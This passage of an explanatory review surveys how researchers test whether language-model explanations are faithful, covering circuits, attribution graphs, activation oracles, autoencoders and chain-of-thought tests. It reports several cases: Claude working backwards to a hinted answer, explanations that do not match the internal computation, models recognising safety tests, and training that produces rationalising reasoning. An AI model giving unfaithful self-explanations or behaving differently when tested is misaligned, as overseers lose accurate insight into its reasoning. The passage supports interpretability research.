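2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and save the output of every component.
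3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. If the logit difference falls, the component was carrying information about the names, so it belongs in the circuit.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task largely by hand and published it in 2023. Others have since automated the search. *MechRL*, for example, trains a program to remove connections one by one and rewards it when the remaining circuit still behaves like the full model.

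### How much of the behaviour does the circuit recover?

To test a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, meaning that they overwrite those activations, and see how much of the behaviour survives:

circuit faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.6 and the fully ablated model 0.2. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. Some studies don't subtract the fully ablated model's score, which would give 2.6/3.0, or about 0.87. The two formulas differ much more when that score is higher. If it were 1.5, the first would give 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, and the second would still give 0.87.

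The test resembles sufficiency for highlights and has a similar difficulty, because the tester has to put something in place of what was removed. There are three common choices:

| Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component was carrying |
| The component's average over many similar sentences | Only what varies between those sentences |
| Its output on a corrupted sentence | Only what differs between the two sentences |

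When zeros replace the activations outside the circuit, the circuit has to include the parts that signal that a name should come next. The other two replacements preserve that signal because a name should come next in every sentence, so they test only how the model selects the right name.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much such choices matter. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they ablated whole components, replacing their activations with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so the second test fits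 their claim better. Replacing activations with values from corrupted sentences gave lower scores than using averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. If the full model scores 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the totals gives 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher figures in the real data.

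The scores also varied greatly between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Someone who wants to know why the model chose "Mary" in a particular sentence can't rely on the 87%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until somebody specifies the ablation, so even a model whose circuit is already known can't settle which ablation is correct. They studied tiny transformers with known circuits, which other researchers had compiled from short programs. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and it has a connection that carries only the position of each character. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys this information, so the circuit needs the connection, whereas patching in values from another input leaves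 the positions unchanged, so the circuit can do without it. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit, but only because they used patching while the "correct" circuit assumed zeros. When the same ablation was used for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Many circuits score much worse than 87%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences that readers often misinterpret at first, such as "After the boy ate the cake fell". One circuit in a small Pythia model had a faithfulness of 3.48, and two circuits in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. A score of 0.07 suggests that most of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.

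Even a perfect score of 1 would show only that the circuit produces the right outputs. Researchers usually also say what each component does, for instance that one head detects the repeated name. These claims about the steps need their own experiments.

### Attribution graphs

A single neuron or attention head often responds to many unrelated things, so a circuit built from them can be hard to put into words. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that tries to avoid this by training a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement imitates the MLPs' output with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

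For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph that links the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the strength of each link as

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s → t) is its weight on the target. If a feature for praise has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 on the output "positive", it contributes 0.6 to that output's score.

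The graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the model. Anthropic's researchers therefore add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's on the prompt. With these terms the graph adds up to the model's output, but nobody can say what an error term represents, so any influence that passes through one remains unexplained. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it can show that information moved from "excellent" to the end of the review, but not why the model attended to "excellent".

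For this reason, a graph has to be checked against the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the idea to an image generator, points out that switching off a feature in the replacement does not validate the graph, because the graph came from the replacement and will agree with it by definition. The paper instead ablates features one at a time in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions.

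In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an attribution graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then Austin. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the published examples are successes, and the researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

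### How a model added 36 and 59

The same study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" into a feature for "a sum near 92". The other handles the last digits, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no carrying step. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, because training it to predict the next word rewarded correct sums however it computed them.

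The explanation is plausible and leads to the right answer, but it describes a different process from the traced one. Most behavioural tests would miss the difference. An observer who believed that the model carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so the explanation could do well on simulatability. The two accounts differ mainly in the errors they predict. If the traced account is correct, weakening the path that estimates the size should produce answers such as 85 or 105, with the right last digit but the wrong tens.

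The finding is about an answer the model gave immediately. If the model had written out the carrying first, its answer could have depended on those written steps. The graph also has the usual unexplained errors.

### Turning activations into sentences

Interpreting an attribution graph takes an expert a lot of work. Several groups have tried to automate interpretation by training language models to describe activations in plain English.

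An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a model that receives the original model's activations along with a question about them. For the film review, we could copy the activations at the word "slow" into the oracle and ask whether the writer liked the film. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations. The last task can use any text without labels, because the text itself contains the right answer.

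In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on unfamiliar problems using auditing benchmarks. In these, the oracle has to uncover something that was trained into a model, such as a secret word that the model hints at but won't reveal. The researchers know what was planted, so they can mark the oracle's answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles matched or exceeded the best existing interpretability methods on these benchmarks. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* finds problems with the conversations and the word-prediction task used to train oracles. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the model itself, and activations from several layers and positions, and inserting the activations with a stronger signal.

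A correct answer from an oracle shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model used it. The activations at "slow" probably record that "excellent" came earlier, so an oracle could answer that the writer liked the film even if the model based its label entirely on the word "film". Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, raised a version of this problem earlier. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes, Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe's accuracy means little until we compare it with its accuracy on a control task of similar complexity, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training.

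Natural language autoencoders check their descriptions in another way. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation z into a text v, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ẑ. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward on which both train:

reward = −2 × (1 − cos(z, ẑ))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction, so a perfect reconstruction scores 0, an unrelated one −2 and an opposite one −4. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain most of the activation's information. The same study found that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, with little loss.

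This reward has the same weakness as training selectors and predictors together, since both can produce a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that nothing in the reward requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The descriptions stay in fluent English because of how training starts and a separate penalty for drifting from that starting point, but fluent English can still carry information that a reader wouldn't notice.

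*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of the autoencoder that received the activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to reconstruct the last. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The researchers then trained a reconstructor on the text of the last 12 tokens, without a description. It explained 64% of the variation in the activations, against about 80% for the full system. A verbaliser could therefore get much of the score by copying the passage, without revealing anything about how the model had processed it. The researchers don't consider this a major problem at present, because the 12-token version did as well as the ordinary version on most of their other evaluations and better on one.

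A stricter test would be to edit the description and see whether the model's prediction changes to match. If the description for the film review includes "the writer is satisfied", we could change "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", reconstruct the activation from the edited description, put it back into the model and check whether the label becomes negative.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal representations a model is able to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a second language model. It measures how a small change to an activation h in a middle layer would affect the final layer, at the current position and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

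J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because an activation might lead to a word in one context by coincidence.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown.

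The removal experiments are the most important evidence because they show that the words aren't just by-products. When the researchers suppressed all the representations the lens can detect, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. So at least some of what a model can report also helps produce its answers, which is one reason a self-explanation might be accurate. But most of the model's features lie outside this set, so there is also reason to expect gaps.

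Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It mostly finds ideas that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is hard to interpret. Like a highlight, its list of words doesn't show how the ideas combined to produce the answer.

### Can models report on their own processing?

The comparison of explanations by Mayne and colleagues left open whether an outside model could have done as well after studying the first model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) included this control in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character, and then trained a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more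 capable model, predicted it correctly only 31.8% of the time.

When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, so it probably hadn't just memorised facts about its old answers. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, not on those with long answers. A model could also succeed by working out its answer internally and then reporting the answer's second character. That would be real self-knowledge, but it wouldn't include the reasons for the answer.

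In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested reports about internal states more directly. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best.

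Two controls strengthen this result. The model almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, and the injections didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". It also had to report noticing something before it named the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. Still, it failed in about 80% of trials under the best conditions, and an injected concept is much simpler to report than the reasons for a decision.

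In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of example explanations produced with existing interpretability methods. The examples explained what a feature represents, how changing an internal activation affects the output, or how much particular input words influence the output. The trained models could explain new cases to some extent. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training another model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable.

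This agrees with Binder and colleagues' result and extends it from behaviour to internal computation. But a model trained this way will also learn the mistakes of the methods that supply its examples, such as flawed word scores.

### Comparing written reasoning with what happens inside

To check whether an ordinary chain of thought is accurate, which a trained explainer doesn't show, researchers compare the written steps with the computation the model performed while writing them.

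In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't compute on its own, and multiply the result by 5. They added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and reached 4. The attribution graph showed that the suggested answer had influenced the 0.8, so the model had worked backwards to the number it needed. The written text doesn't show this. When the problem involved an easy square root instead, the graph matched the written steps.

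*What Would Falsify It?* uses a planted bias, like the one in Turpin and colleagues' experiments, as a known cause of the answer. It also separates what caused the answer from what caused the explanation once the answer was fixed. Most tests change the input or the text and look at the output, so they can't show whether the answer and the explanation have the same internal cause. To test this, one can patch an activation that influences the answer and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

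Sun lists several recent studies that make such comparisons with features, concept directions or circuits. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) copied a small set of features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the correct answers to school maths problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Written reasoning therefore seems to change the larger model's internal computation in a way that helps it answer, but the result doesn't show that the written steps describe that change.

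Shen and colleagues went further and tried to score individual chains of thought. Their method has five steps:

1. In each sentence, select a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions.
2. Trace an attribution graph for those tokens and compress it into a list of numbers. This represents the internal computation.
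3. Average the model's activations over the whole sentence at one middle layer. This represents the written reasoning.
4. For each of the two versions, link every sentence to the next one, and add links between sentences with similar numbers.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of linked sentences. The greater the distance, the more likely the reasoning is to be unfaithful.

The method traces only selected tokens because tracing every token of a long chain would take far too much computation. Shen and colleagues report that it detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets.

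The labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so a high score means agreement with people's judgements of the text, not with an independent record of the model's reasoning. The numbers that represent the written reasoning are also internal activations, so a large distance means that two measurements of the same network disagree. That may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify a false statement in the text.

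Sun also notes that an explanation may match selected internal signals but cover only part of the computation. Suppose a model writes "Strong praise, mild complaint" about the film review, and we find a feature for praise that pushes the label towards "positive". The word "film" could still have had a larger effect through a feature we didn't trace or through an error term. To find out how much the praise feature contributes, we would have to switch it off in the original model. If the probability of "positive" fell only from 0.90 to 0.80, most of the support for the label would still be unexplained.

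## Do the tests of faithfulness agree, and what do they measure?

Suppose a model reads the review "excellent, and not boring" and labels it positive with probability 0.90. One method highlights "excellent" and another highlights "not". We can test each highlight by keeping only the highlighted word, which gives its sufficiency, or by removing it, which gives its comprehensiveness:

| Highlight | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
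|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

"Excellent" does better on sufficiency because it is enough for a positive label by itself. The label also depends on "not", which does better on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves the review calling something boring. Both results are correct, so which highlight is more faithful depends on whether a highlight is meant to show the words that were enough for the label or the words the label depended on.

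Shanklin and colleagues proved that three tests can disagree in this way about a single prediction. The tests are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drops in the model's score that an explanation predicts and the drops that occur. Their model has four input features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treated the two features that the explanation scored highest as the highlight.

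| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a model score of just 1. This can happen even in a fairly regular model like this one, where adding a feature never lowers the score.

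### Three choices behind a test

According to Shanklin and colleagues, designing a test involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what the model should do on them if the explanation is faithful, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight tests in this form, including these five:

| Test | Altered inputs | Result that counts as faithful | Combination |
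|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted words | The model's score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the highlighted words | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | The top-ranked parts altered, at several cut-offs | The score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The score falls by the predicted amount | Average squared error |
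| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of words removed | The score falls more when the removed words have a higher total importance | Correlation |

Tests of written reasoning involve the same choices, although Shanklin and colleagues only discuss highlights and feature scores. The early-answering test cuts the reasoning short and treats a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. The paraphrase test rewords the reasoning and treats an unchanged answer as a sign of faithfulness. A model that never changes its answer will therefore fail the first test and pass the second. The unlearning test doesn't fit this description because it changes the model instead of its input.

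Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement between tests to these three choices, not to rival ideas of what faithfulness is or to errors in measuring the same thing. If they are right, more accurate measurement won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide what readers should learn from the explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit

How an explanation will be used can narrow the choice of test. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason. The law therefore requires faithfulness, but it doesn't specify a test for it.

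Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to report when a machine-learning model denies an applicant credit. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that this procedure ranks possible notices in the same order as one faithfulness test does. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the drop in risk score with the number of factors in each group that the notice names.

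A notice should explain why the application failed when others succeeded and show applicants where they fell short. Both are reasons to use a reference profile that only just qualifies. One example in the official interpretation does this by using the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' example uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile for every factor. Suppose three years of credit history is enough for approval and the strong profile has twelve. An applicant with four years could then receive a notice that their history was too short, although it met the standard.

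It is less clear how to treat factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
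| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could miss factors that matter. If two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter. Deleting one word at a time failed for the same reason in "mediocre, maybe even bad". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports using a reference near the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to divide joint effects.

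### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

All eight tests run an unchanged model on altered inputs and examine its outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests can't establish faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the model's internal reasoning. In their view, the tests measure whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another, which they call self-consistency.

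Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. It could also use the same components for both and still contradict itself. This disagreement is about what faithfulness is, so better altered inputs wouldn't resolve it.

They propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how the input affects the answer with how it affects the explanation:

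1. Calculate the Shapley value φ of each input token for the answer.
2. Turn these values into shares, so that their absolute values add up to 1: share of token j = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. Calculate the shares for every token of the explanation in the same way, and average them over the explanation.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. A score of 1 means that the input affected the answer and the explanation in the same proportions.

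The third step of the paper's formula averages absolute values, which would rule out negative scores. But the paper reports many negative scores, so the actual calculation must have kept the signs.

Suppose only three words of our usual film review matter:

| Word | Share for the answer | Share for explanation A | Share for explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "film" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
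| "slow" | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| CC-SHAP | | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Explanation B could be accurate even though it seems much less consistent with the answer. It could read, "The reviewer admires the acting, and that outweighs the complaint about pace." The word "slow" makes the label "positive" less likely, so its share for the answer is negative. It also makes the model more likely to write "complaint about pace", so its share for the explanation is positive. An explanation can therefore get a lower score for correctly mentioning evidence against the answer. This casts doubt on Parcalabescu and Frank's view that similar contributions are a necessary condition for faithfulness.

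Their objection also applies to CC-SHAP, as they acknowledge. They regard it as a step closer to the model's internal workings because it shows how much each input token contributes. But Shapley values are computed by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes, so two models with different internal processes would get the same score if their outputs depended on the input in the same way.

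The objection matters more for a claim about internal steps, such as carrying the 1, than for the claim that "not" affected the label, which we can check by changing the word.

### The same models under different tests

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran CC-SHAP and existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. This table shows the percentage of chains of thought that passed five of the tests on the common-sense task ComVE:

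| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased input | 18% | 43% | 100% |
| Early answering | 11% | 52% | 0% |
| Filler | 10% | 39% | 0% |
| Added mistakes | 17% | 43% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 77% | 64% | 100% |

GPT-2 gets a perfect faithfulness score on two tests and zero on the other three. Parcalabescu and Frank explain that it is insensitive to the changes the tests make. A model scores well on the biased-input and paraphrase tests by keeping its answer, and on the others by changing it. GPT-2 was right 49% of the time, about what we would expect from guessing, so we can't learn much about how it reasons from either the zeros or the perfect scores.

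The ranking of the Llama models also depends on the test. The larger one does better on four tests but worse on the paraphrase test.

When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests on some of the models, the existing tests gave considerably different results because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP was much more stable. The researchers count this as an advantage, but it may also be a weakness. If a model gives different reasons on different runs, some may be more accurate than others, and a good measure should then score them differently.

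### Checking the tests against known answers

We could tell which test to trust if we already knew which explanations were faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the knowledge stored in models to try to create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful.

Suppose we edit one copy of a model to believe that Berlin is the capital of France, and another to believe that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should say no, but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful to the first copy, and the same sentence with "London" should be unfaithful to it. A good test run on the first copy should give the Berlin explanation the higher score. The test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it does:

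diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Zaman and Srivastava created pairs for four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that require several facts. In one counting question, the model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The correct answer is two. After an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason.

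These are some of the results for chains of thought. A test that guessed would score about 0.5.

| Test | Facts, Qwen 2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen 2.5 7B | Counting, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
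| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

The filler test did best of all on facts with Qwen, but with Gemma it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher about 72% of the time. The paraphrase test was the most reliable, though it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight combinations of task and model. No test did so on the questions that required several facts. Larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, didn't consistently improve the results.

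These results are bad for the tests, but they also depend on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model by putting false statements in the prompt, without changing its weights. To check the edits, they measured how well the edited model predicted each explanation, assuming it would predict the faithful one better. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for less than half of the analogies. We therefore can't conclude much from the analogy scores, because we don't know whether the explanations labeled faithful really were.

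When the researchers edited Qwen's weights instead, the filler test's score on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the early-answering test's score fell from 0.752 to 0.484. The filler test's best results may therefore depend on having the false statement in the prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and conclude that the choice of method doesn't significantly alter the results. But the high correlation depends on two pass-or-fail tests that scored near zero with both methods. Without them, the correlation among the remaining six scores is negative.

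Near-zero scores can come from ties, because a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations in a pair the same result, and diagnosticity counts ties as failures. The counterfactual test, which scored 0.000, never ranked the faithful explanation higher, but it may have tied on every pair. The researchers also found that tests scored much higher when they measured changes in probability instead of passing or failing each explanation. On facts, for example, this raised the filler test's score for Qwen from 0.008 to 0.824. Some of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, since random numbers would score about 0.5, while a test that passed or failed explanations by coin flip would score 0.25.

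Human labels wouldn't establish whether a model's reasoning is faithful, because people see only the text. If experimenters instead edit a belief of their choice into the model, they know what a faithful explanation should reflect, provided the model then relies on that belief.

### Training on one test and measuring with another

Without known answers, we can still ask whether different tests reward the same things. Sun and colleagues used a framework called FaithMATE to sample 40 chains of thought for each question and score them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured whether its reasoning also improved on the other tests.

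The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets (OpenBookQA and LogiQA) and six tests. Four were contextual tests that alter the reasoning text: early answering, added mistakes, paraphrase and filler. The other two were CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on, and the unlearning test, which is parametric because it changes the model's weights.

Training on one of the four contextual tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 settings on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. So the tests have something in common, but improving on one doesn't guarantee improving on another. Training on the added-mistakes test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 settings. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the added-mistakes test rewards sensitivity to changes in the reasoning, while the paraphrase test rewards stability.

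Training on the unlearning test improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 settings on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that it is the more reliable target, but these counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They include CC-SHAP, and the LogiQA count leaves out one way of training the Llama model because the results were exceptionally poor. If we count only the four contextual tests and include every setting, we get:

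| Trained on | Measured with | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One contextual test | Another contextual test | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Unlearning test | Contextual tests | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| One contextual test | Unlearning test | 40 of 48 (83%) |

Counted this way, improvements carried over from contextual tests to the unlearning test slightly more often than in the opposite direction. Without the poor Llama setting, they carried over in 36 of 44 cases in each direction, so the evidence for a difference in reliability is weak.

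Most of the improvements were also small. On OpenBookQA, training on the unlearning test raised the added-mistakes score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by an average of only 0.003. Training directly on added mistakes raised it by 0.036.

To see what the tests reward, Sun and colleagues read the chains of thought whose scores had risen most. Many now supported the chosen answer better. One question was which of four wheels would stop a car more quickly. Before training, a Qwen model's chain of thought favored dry brake pads, which weren't an option, and its answer was wet pads. After training, its answer was the same, but the chain of thought now supported it with the claim that water increases friction by acting as "a bonding agent". The answer was still wrong, but the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

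The higher score is reasonable if we want to know whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. But it doesn't show that, before training, the model chose wet pads because of a belief about friction.

Eight chains had large gains only on the added-mistakes test. Training had mostly removed unnecessary text from these chains, cutting their average length from 899 to 730 characters while keeping the main argument. A model can apparently improve its score on this test by being more concise.

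Of the 20 chains that improved most on the unlearning test, no more than three were also in the top 20 for any one contextual test. Average scores can therefore rise together even when the tests disagree about which explanations improved. Sun and colleagues claim only that their experiments show how the tests are related, not that any of them is valid.

### Comparing explanations scored by different tests

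Scores from different tests can't show which type of explanation is the most faithful, because the tests measure different quantities. Comprehensiveness, used for highlights, is a fall in probability. CCT, used for free-text reasons, is a correlation, and the early-answering score, used for chains of thought, is an area above a curve. The published results also come from different models and tasks.

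Even scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable. In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, while Sun and colleagues removed a third of the reasoning and measured the change in the answer's probability. Sun and colleagues also used a different method in the test that adds mistakes, replacing a single word with its opposite.

A fair comparison between explanation types must use the same model, the same inputs and a test that suits both types. For example, phi-CCT compares the influence of inserted words with whether an explanation mentions them. It could score both highlights and free-text reasons, but it would ignore anything a free-text reason said about how the words worked together.

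Simulatability measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. It allows the broadest comparison because an observer can use almost any type of explanation this way, but the score depends on how informative the explanation is as well as how accurate. Suppose a model rates the review "excellent, and not boring" as positive. One explanation highlights "not", and another is a sentence stating that "not" turns a complaint into praise. Only the second helps an observer predict what will happen if "boring" becomes "funny", so the highlight will get a lower score even if it is entirely accurate.

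Sun concludes that no single type of explanation or measure is enough for every task. Using several tests helps most when they reward different behaviour. GPT-2 would have seemed perfectly faithful on the biased-input and paraphrase tests alone, because its answers never changed. But the early answering test showed that its answers also stayed the same when part of its reasoning was missing.

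## Can training make explanations more faithful?

Training usually requires examples of the right output, but nobody can write faithful explanations in advance. Suppose one model labels our film review positive mainly because of the word "film", and another because of "excellent". Each needs a different explanation, and an annotator who sees only the review can't tell which to write. Cheah and colleagues also point out that each training step changes the model, so an explanation that was accurate at the start may be wrong by the end.

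Researchers take the training signal from the model's own behaviour, by changing its inputs and recording what it does. But training on this signal could change either the explanation or the behaviour. If a model relies on the word "film" but writes that "excellent" was decisive, it could learn to write "film" or to rely on "excellent". Both would raise its score on most faithfulness tests, but only the first shows users the flaw. The second may remove the flaw, but it doesn't explain decisions the old model already made, such as refusing someone a loan.

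### Imitating constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built explanations that were likely to be faithful and trained models to imitate them. They used two Tulu 2 models, which are versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each text, they used deletion to find the word that mattered most to the model's label, then built a word list, a redaction and an edit around it. In "I hate waking up early", the word might be "hate", and the edit "I love waking up early." The model itself suggested the replacement word for the edit. Doi and colleagues trained on 50,000 such explanations at a time, then applied the self-consistency check of Madsen and colleagues to new texts. These are the pass rates for the larger model before and after training:

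| Task | Word list | Redaction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
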